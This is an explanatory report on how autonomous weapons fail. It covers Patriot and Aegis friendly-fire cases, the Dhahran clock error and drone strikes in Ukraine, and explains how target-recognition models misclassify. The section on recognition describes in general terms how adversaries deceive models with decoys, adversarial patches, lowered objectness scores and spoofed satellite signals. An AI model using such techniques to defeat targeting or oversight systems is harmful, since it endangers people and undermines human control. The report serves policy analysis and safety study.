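# How autonomous military systems malfunction, are deceived and are hacked, and why the consequences differ in war

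## What these weapons are and what counts as a failure

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including systems that shoot down incoming missiles and missiles that home in on enemy radar emissions. More recently, software that recognises objects in camera images has made possible drones that search a battlefield for vehicles or people and attack what they find. Autonomous weapons can go wrong in three ways: they malfunction, an enemy feeds them false information, or an enemy breaks into their software or communications.

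This definition follows the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which specialists usually call Directive 3000.09. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments use something close to it, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view". In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence instead reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a definition so demanding that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none. It softened the wording in 2022. In 2026 a group of government experts that meets at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It is largely the same as the American definition but adds that the weapon must be able to engage a target in a way that causes death. Lundgren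 and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill the people it falls on.

The standard definition does not require artificial intelligence. A purely mechanical device can meet it, and Lundgren and Wood point out that even landmines do, though the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The term therefore covers machines that fail in very different ways. An interceptor that fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain course can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. A drone with a trained recognition model can misidentify what is in a photograph, which the interceptor cannot do because it relies only on speed and course.

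### The steps of an attack

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting a target. An attack begins with activation, in which an operator sets the search area, the category of target (such as armoured vehicles) and perhaps a time limit, then launches the drone. If the weapon is fully autonomous, this may be the last human input into the choice of what it hits.

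The drone then navigates to the area. It works out its position from satellite signals, from motion sensors that register each turn and acceleration, or by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Once there, it uses a camera, a heat sensor, a radar or a radio receiver to collect data about the scene.

Classification comes next. In a drone with a recognition model, the software compares each object in view with patterns learned from example images and scores how well the object fits the target category. It counts the object as a target if the score is above a threshold that developers or operators set beforehand. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon overlook fewer real targets but produces more false positives, which are objects that the software wrongly classifies as targets.

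The software "decides" only by applying a rule, which is to attack if the object has passed the threshold, lies inside the permitted area and has appeared before time runs out. The Department of Defense calls this step target selection. The drone then steers into the object, correcting its course if the object moves, and detonates. An attack by one weapon on one target is called an engagement.

An operator may be able to call off an attack up to the last seconds, provided that there is a working radio link and somebody is watching. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, can remove this option at any point, and some drones fly without a link from the start. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when such drones operate behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the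 strike.

### Degrees of autonomy

The operator of a remotely piloted drone looks through its camera, recognises the target, decides to attack and steers until impact. The drone itself does little more than sense and stabilise its own flight. If it loses its link to the operator, the attack usually stops.

In other weapons, the software steers only the final approach, after the pilot has marked a target on the screen, so jamming close to the target no longer protects it. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous if a human keeps control over which individual targets or specific groups of targets they engage. The software is still allowed to find, track, identify and rank potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them and time the shot. If the software mislabels a target and the operator approves it, the operator has still formally selected it.

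An autonomous weapon also selects its targets. The class includes what the department in 2012 called human-supervised weapons, which let an operator watch the engagement and stop it, though no one has to approve a target before the weapon attacks.

Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend as much on how people use it as on how engineers built it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when no human can see what the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) has found. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. A missile that attacks the crew's chosen target when fired at a lone ship in open water may pick a different one when fired into a crowded strait.

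### What is in use in 2026

Missile interceptors and radar-homing missiles are the long-established examples. The use of drones that select human targets is newer and less well documented. In June 2026 a report emerged that Ukrainian forces had tested drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in a "Terminator mode" in which they attacked without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. If it happened as described, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. According to another Small Wars Journal article, ten quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's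 rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established and counts "at least two". The only participant he quotes is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones' maker, who said: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Kokhanovskyy also wants Ukraine to change its rules, so he has a reason to present the test as a success. Even on his account, the test would show little about classification, because software set to destroy everything in an area has hardly anything to tell apart. It offers no evidence that the drones could have distinguished a soldier from a farmer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports a second case, in July 2026, in which a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

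A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement may not cover automated defences that run on fixed rules rather than AI, though these can still meet the department's own definition of an autonomous weapon system. It also describes only the present. The targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 envisages AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on preparations for the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

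### Failure and unintended engagement in Directive 3000.09

The glossary of the US Department of Defense directive gives the most useful official account of how such weapons go wrong. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its explicitly open-ended list of possible causes includes human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy actions, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

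Because the definition says "intended or designed", it includes systems that work as designed but not as the operator intended. A satellite navigation receiver that locks on to the strongest signal it picks up is working as designed, even when the enemy is transmitting that signal. The operator did not intend this, so it counts as a failure. A definition limited to broken parts and faulty code would miss most cases of deception.

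The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two and found that the new glossary repeats the list of causes, as well as the definition of an autonomous weapon system without the word "human" before "operator". Garamone's official notice, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), also describes the core as unchanged. The main text did change in one important way. The 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The newer wording also covers someone who quietly corrupts a target list without taking control of the system. The 2023 text may not stand for long, since President Trump ordered an updated directive on 5 June 2026, according to the Associated Press'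 *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lundgren and Wood were still citing the 2023 wording as the US definition in November 2026.

The directive aims to prevent unintended engagements. The Department of Defense's 2012 glossary defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects that human operators did not intend to target. They include collateral damage (harm to people and things near a target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures do not lead to an unintended engagement, as when a drone loses its way and crashes in an empty field. The definition depends on the operator's intention rather than the victim's identity, so it includes an accidental attack on an enemy soldier but excludes a commander's deliberate attack on civilians.

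Autonomy makes it harder to tell what the operator intended, because he may have had only a category of target in mind. If the category was "military lorries" and the weapon hits one he never knew existed, that is presumably what he intended. He did not intend it to hit a baker's lorry of the same shape, though the software may have given both lorries the same score.

Two bodies of law govern the use of such weapons to kill people. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs the use of force in armed conflict. Policing falls under human rights law, whose law-enforcement standard allows police to kill only where strictly necessary to protect life.

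### Malfunction, spoofing and hacking

The department's list includes both programming errors and enemy cyberattacks. Grouping them makes sense for policy because either can lead to the same unintended engagement, but their explanations and remedies differ. It helps to sort the list by whether an enemy caused the failure and, if so, how the enemy reached the system.

A malfunction is any failure to work as intended that an enemy did not cause. This definition is broader than the department's, which treats malfunction as one entry in a longer list. It includes operator error, confusing displays, bad code, communication links that drop without enemy interference, and situations the designers did not foresee. Spoofing means feeding a system false inputs through its normal sensors or receivers, without access to its software. Decoys count as spoofing because a plywood tank deceives a camera in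 the same way that a false satellite signal deceives a navigation receiver. Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to a system's software, data or commands. It includes tampering in the supply chain, which can happen years before the weapon is launched.

An attacker can use radio signals to deceive a weapon or to hack it. A false position signal that reaches the navigation receiver is spoofing, a form of deception. A forged order that the weapon accepts over its command link is hacking, because the sender has gained access to the weapon's commands.

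Jamming blocks signals, usually the ones a weapon uses to fix its position or the ones an operator would use to recall it. It isn't a malfunction, because an enemy causes it, and it isn't deception or hacking, because it supplies no false input and gives no access to the software. A fail-safe weapon, which enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, would break off the attack if jammed. A weapon without that feature may continue, using the last information it received.

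The three causes do not reach every step of an attack in the same way:

| Step | Malfunction | Spoofing | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The operator enters the wrong area or target category | No direct route | An intruder changes the settings, or has already planted code |
| Navigation | Motion sensors drift and the position error grows | False satellite signals shift the calculated position | An intruder alters the route or the stored map |
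| Sensing | Fog, glare or damage degrades the image | A decoy presents a false object | An intruder alters the data behind the sensor |
| Classification | The model mislabels a scene unlike its training images | An adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, makes the model misread it | An intruder tampers with the model or its training data |
| Decision | A coding error applies the wrong rule | No direct route | An intruder lowers the threshold or edits the target list |
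| Strike | Steering or fuse fails | A decoy draws the weapon off its course | An intruder redirects the weapon |
| Recall | The link drops or the abort command does not work | The operator sees the same false picture and has no reason to abort | An intruder blocks the abort command |

Spoofing does not directly change the rule used in the decision step. The software correctly applies that rule to a wrong position or label, so inspecting the code afterwards would reveal no fault. Hacking can leave traces in the software, though a competent intruder will try to remove them. Investigators who have only the wreckage of a drone in the wrong building may therefore be unable to tell which of the three causes put it there. If the drone flew without a link, there may also be no recording from its camera.

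## Malfunctions in automated weapons already in service

Most of what investigators know about malfunctions in automated weapons comes from air defence. Crews have very little time to react to an incoming missile, so armies and navies use computers to detect, track and label objects in the sky. When one of these systems fails to protect its own side, or fires on it, the armed forces can question the crew and examine the software, which they can rarely do after an attack behind enemy lines.

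The US Army's Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers, and its crew can control the interceptors by hand or let the computer control them. In automatic mode, a Patriot is an autonomous weapon system. Even when a crew member must approve each shot, the crew relies on the computer's labels to identify what is in the air.

### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

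On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery protecting the nearby air base was running at the time. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a GAO audit for a committee of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

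The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that moves like a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and marks out an area of airspace, called the range gate, around that point. The computer then discards everything outside the gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the software treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can fire. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

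The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a position, it had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary because its digits repeat forever, as the digits of one third do in decimal. The registers in which the computer did its arithmetic held only 24 bits, so it dropped the digits that did not fit.

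GAO's figures match a computer that kept 23 binary digits after the point. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³ gives 838,860.8. The computer kept the 838,860 and lost the 0.8, which made its "tenth of a second" too short by 0.8 ÷ 2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds. But 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million of these errors add up to 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated how the error grew with running time:

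| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target falls outside the gate. The shift of 687 metres implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a lower speed for the Scud, about 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed the shift would be closer to 575 metres, and the missile would still be well outside the gate.

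The error would hardly have mattered in the war that engineers designed the Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving on. In Saudi Arabia, the Army put Patriot batteries in fixed positions and left them on. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

By then the Army had known about the drift for two weeks. Israeli commanders, who were also using Patriots against Scuds, had attached data recorders to theirs. US commanders had decided not to, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot project office learned from the Israeli data that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. However, officials assumed that other crews did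 not run their batteries for 8 hours at a time, and they never worked out how long a battery could run before it became useless. The calculation is simple. At the rate in the Israeli data, the gate shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours, and the battery can then no longer track a Scud.

On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" without telling them how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

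Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set its clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the gate on target without new software. The battery might still have missed the Scud, since GAO explained only why it did not engage. The rounding error was a machine fault, but it stayed dangerous because officials who knew about it did not tell the crews how long the computer could safely run between restarts.

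### Patriots and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both men on board. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament, the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile and fired under its self-defence rules. Such missiles home in on radar emissions and therefore threaten the battery itself.

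Patriot crews work from a screen that shows the computer's conclusions as icons, MIT Technology Review explains. In this case the icon stood for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the software had compared the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent with preprogrammed criteria. These criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.

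A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the error. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. The Tornado sent no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in its IFF equipment, which seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the battery had no way to tell a broken transponder from a threat. In that respect IFF is the opposite of fail-safe, because a fault in it makes a friendly aircraft look hostile.

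The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the US military's investigation, which attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists more contributory factors, most of them American: the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures and "autonomous Patriot battery operation". Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its usual connection to other units, not that it chose its own targets. A better connection could have given the crew a second opinion on what was approaching.

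The two accounts are compatible. The transponder's failure was a machine fault. The classification software worked as programmed, but its criteria were too wide, so that error was human even though the crew received it as a computer's conclusion. The crew then followed rules that allowed them to fire on that conclusion. Narrower criteria or a cockpit warning that the transponder had failed might have prevented the attack.

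In a separate incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died in total and that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft and nine missiles. The percentage comes from only eleven cases and doesn't account for friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely.

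The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board considered the system a substantial success against missiles, but concluded that Patriots had been given too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised the equipment used to tell friend from enemy and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The board's members were puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

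Giving the crew a larger role helps only if they are equipped to disagree with the computer. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

People in this position are prone to automation bias, which means relying too much on an automated system. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes it as a cause of accidents in fields from aviation to medicine. People who have accepted a computer's answer tend to ignore evidence against it or not look for any, especially when they are short of time. The Tornado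 case fits the pattern, although a crew who believed a missile was coming at them also had a sensible reason not to wait.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Navy reported no deaths or major injuries.

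The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that had attacked the ships that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explain how this happened, based on the Navy's investigation.

The cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently for weeks. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Navy also discovered software faults that affected IFF in Aegis, the automated combat system used by many of its warships.

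The crew might have compensated for these faults, but the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was failing, because reports of the problem had not travelled properly up the chain of command. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The cruiser had taken no part in planning that day's strikes and had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

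The captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement. Investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given the information available to him, but also that he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

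U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only human and organisational causes in its public summary: too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Navy relieved the captain of his command, and a senior officer described 15 new training initiatives. Another officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis, which suggests that technical faults also contributed.

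A reliable warning that IFF was down would probably have been the easiest safeguard. As with the Tornado, the danger came more from people believing the equipment worked than from the fault itself. If the crew had known that friendly jets might fail to identify themselves, they would have had reason to wait or to check by radio.

### Three American jets over Kuwait, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports an Army finding that radar had not detected the drone, which struck about 20 minutes after an all-clear. The missed detection does not prove a malfunction, since a working radar can also miss a target.

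Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after the strike, and that day friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over the country. All six crew members survived. Early speculation was that a ground-based air defence system had shot them down, which would have made the case similar to the Patriot shootdowns. But Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem* cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources as saying that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 shot down all three. Investigators were checking whether the American jets' identification equipment had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew their planned routes.

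*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire. Neither government appears to have published official findings on the cause. If the account of the Kuwaiti pilot is right, he made the decisive mistake. In that case, the incident counts as a malfunction in an automated weapon only if faulty identification equipment misled him.

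### Whether accidents are inevitable

In each of the three cases with published findings, investigators could name something that would have prevented the outcome. Even so, careful organisations may not be able to eliminate such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of hazardous technologies such as nuclear power, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are built in a way that makes serious accidents inevitable sooner or later, however careful their operators are. By "normal" he meant that these accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent.

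Complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to accidents in which small faults combine faster than anyone can understand them. In a complex system, so many parts affect one another that operators cannot easily tell which one caused a failure. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one immediately affects the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings contradicted their idea of how the plant could behave.

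In its 2016 paper, UNIDIR applied this theory to autonomous weapons, which it expected to be complex and tightly coupled, or at least to be part of larger systems that are. Trained recognition models would add to the problem, because even the people who run them do not fully understand what the models have learned. Armed forces also have goals that compete with safety. A commander may want a weapon to keep radio silence to avoid detection, although this prevents the operator from monitoring it. The commander may also not want the weapon to be too predictable, because that would make it easier to counter.

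A common remedy for unreliable parts is to add backups. UNIDIR objects that each backup adds parts that can interact unexpectedly, and that people take more risks when they feel protected. The Gettysburg incident gives some support to the second point. The ship had several ways of recognising a friendly jet, and its crew expected them to work, although several were unreliable at the time.

UNIDIR is also doubtful about treating a human operator as the backup. Automation gives the operator a new and sometimes harder task, though designers often imagine that it only leaves the person with less to do. The operator must understand what the machine is doing and notice when it goes wrong. This is particularly difficult when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, in situations the operator has not learned to anticipate, and gives little indication of what it will do next. An operator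 who is legally responsible for such a machine may become a scapegoat for something he could not control.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carrier crews, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that have fewer accidents than the dangers of their work would suggest. These organisations worry constantly about failure, train continually, let people close to a problem act on it and learn from small mistakes before they become large ones. The researchers also think backups work, because enough unreliable parts can make up a reliable system. UNIDIR sets out the disagreement in a table taken from the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* compared the two theories using the history of nuclear weapons.

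The Dhahran failure supports the optimists. It came from a single error, not from hidden interactions between many parts. The error grew in proportion to running time, so one set of measurements was enough to predict when it would become critical. The Army had two weeks to tell crews to restart their computers, and an organisation with better habits would have done so.

The Gettysburg shootdown looks more like Perrow's kind of accident. A landing helicopter, a lapse in the data network, a faulty identification system and a change of plan would each have been manageable alone. But investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable, and the Navy has responded as the optimists would recommend, with more training and software fixes. Perrow's supporters could reply that any chain of events looks avoidable in hindsight. The crew did not know beforehand which of many irregularities would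 matter. The accident is also awkward for the optimists because it happened in an aircraft carrier's strike group, and carriers are one of their favourite examples, though the worst mistakes occurred on the cruiser.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that armed forces don't reliably learn from their mistakes. The Defense Science Board found that the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft was already known, and in 2024 the Navy lost a jet partly because of the same kind of weakness.

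Neither theory gives a failure rate. An accident with a fixed chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen eventually, so "inevitable" could describe a disaster every month or one every thousand years. Perrow's argument is a good reason not to promise zero accidents, but it cannot by itself show that an autonomous weapon is less safe than the alternative.

Soldiers also make mistakes when no computer has labelled the target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that compared sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting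 machines make the decision in close combat on the ground.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that a weapon's risk depends on how much damage it can do before somebody corrects it. That damage increases with the danger of the task and the time the correction takes. A weapon that needs approval before each engagement gives its operator a chance to stop after the first error, whereas one that needs no approval could in the worst case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Keeping a person involved can therefore limit the damage even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine would.

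High-reliability methods help less with the second kind of weapon because these methods rely on attentive people close to the equipment. The Gettysburg had such people aboard, and a pilot could see the missile coming, but the ship still fired twice within about a minute. It did not fire at a third Super Hornet that it had also targeted. If a drone has no link to an operator, nobody can stop it from attacking again.

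## How target recognition errs and how it is deceived

After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could read the Patriot's classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A drone that recognises objects in camera images has no written criteria. Its developers collect thousands of labelled images, and a training program uses them to produce a very large set of numbers that lets the drone tell a tank from a tractor. Even the developers cannot translate these numbers into criteria, so it is hard to predict what the drone will get wrong.

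### How a model turns an image into a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in red, green and blue. A recognition model uses this grid to calculate one number for each class of object it covers. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The early layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels.

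Training sets the weights. The program runs a labelled image through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with the next image, and may do so millions of times.

In a common design, a final step called softmax converts the raw numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a model with three classes gives an image 5 for "tank", 3 for "lorry" and 1 for "car". The powers are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so "tank" gets 87 per cent. That 87 per cent is the confidence score that the weapon's attack rule compares with its threshold.

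The 87 per cent is the tank's share among the three classes the model covers, not the probability that the object is a tank. If the camera passes over a combine harvester, the formula still divides 100 per cent between tank, lorry and car, and "tank" may get most of it. Developers can add a class for "none of these", but they need example images for it, and they cannot collect images of everything a drone might fly over.

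A model has to find an object in a wide scene before it can label it. Models that do both are called detectors. Many detectors draw boxes around parts of the image and give each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. If the score is too low, the software drops the box, whatever the object's class. An enemy can therefore try to hide a vehicle by lowering the objectness score, without having to change the label.

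### Scenes unlike the training images

A model's error rate on test images holds only for similar images. Training tunes the model to whatever features happen to separate the classes in the training images. If most of the tanks in those images stood on bare earth and most of the lorries on roads, the model may label a vehicle partly by the ground beneath it. Snow, smoke or a different camera can then change the label even though the vehicle is the same.

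Recognising targets from the air is particularly difficult. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, note that vehicles seen from above are often very small, close together and ambiguous, and that changes in viewpoint, scale, light and surroundings make detectors less reliable. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used a resolution of 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel. At that resolution, a car 4.5 metres long is about 80 pixels long, and a person half a metre across is about nine pixels wide, which leaves very little detail to distinguish a rifle from a rake. If the same camera flies twice as high, both numbers halve.

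Target recognition works much less well in combat, even on large vehicles. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the target recognition range of Ukrainian drones at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier systems. CSIS adds that the models need a continuous supply of new battlefield images to stay accurate, because the enemy keeps changing how it evades them.

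A person usually notices when something looks strange, but a model's confidence score may not drop, because the score compares the known classes with each other and doesn't directly measure how familiar the image is. The attack rule uses only the score, so an unfamiliar scene can trigger an attack as readily as a familiar one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a weapon's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low, because targets are usually rare among the objects it scans. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. Its model detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of the other objects as targets. The drone raises 19 correct alarms (95 per cent of 20) and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,980), so about 84 per cent of its alarms are false.

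A loitering munition attacks only once. If it comes across the objects in random order and attacks the first one that passes the threshold, it has an 84 per cent chance of hitting something that is not a target. The same model would do far better over a battlefield crowded with enemy vehicles, as the second row of the table shows. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
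|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets in 10,000 objects, 95% detected, 1% false positives | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 2,000 targets in 10,000 objects, same model | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
| 20 targets, higher threshold: 80% detected, 0.1% false positives | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| 20 targets, unfamiliar scene: 95% detected, 3% false positives | 19 | 299 | 94% |

A higher threshold helps a lot in this example, although the system misses three more targets. But developers choose the threshold using the images they have. If the false positive rate triples in snow, the weapon may not detect the change, and the commander may not learn of it before the attack.

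The calculation also assumes that errors on the 10,000 objects are independent. A model that mistakes one tractor for a target will probably mistake others of the same type, so errors come in clusters. A drone flying over a district where farmers use that tractor could make errors at a much higher rate than the average.

Most of the AI guidance used in Ukraine avoids this problem because it steers only the final approach, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A human has already picked the target out from thousands of other objects, so the software only has to track it.

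Success with this kind of guidance is therefore weak evidence of how well a drone would search on its own. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, drones had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. That is a demanding test of whether a drone can find a vehicle when one is present, but to learn how often it would attack something else, testers would have to fly it over many farms, car parks and villages with no target in them.

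### The strike in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Operators can also reduce false alarms by sending the weapon to a small area where the software has few objects to sort. Russian operators appear to have done this in the attack on Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians. The fullest account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August 2026, which Hindustan Times and other outlets have summarised.

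The operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. On arrival, the software was supposed to choose a specific object to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, one drone failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded short of its target. It hit the wall of an apartment block, near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

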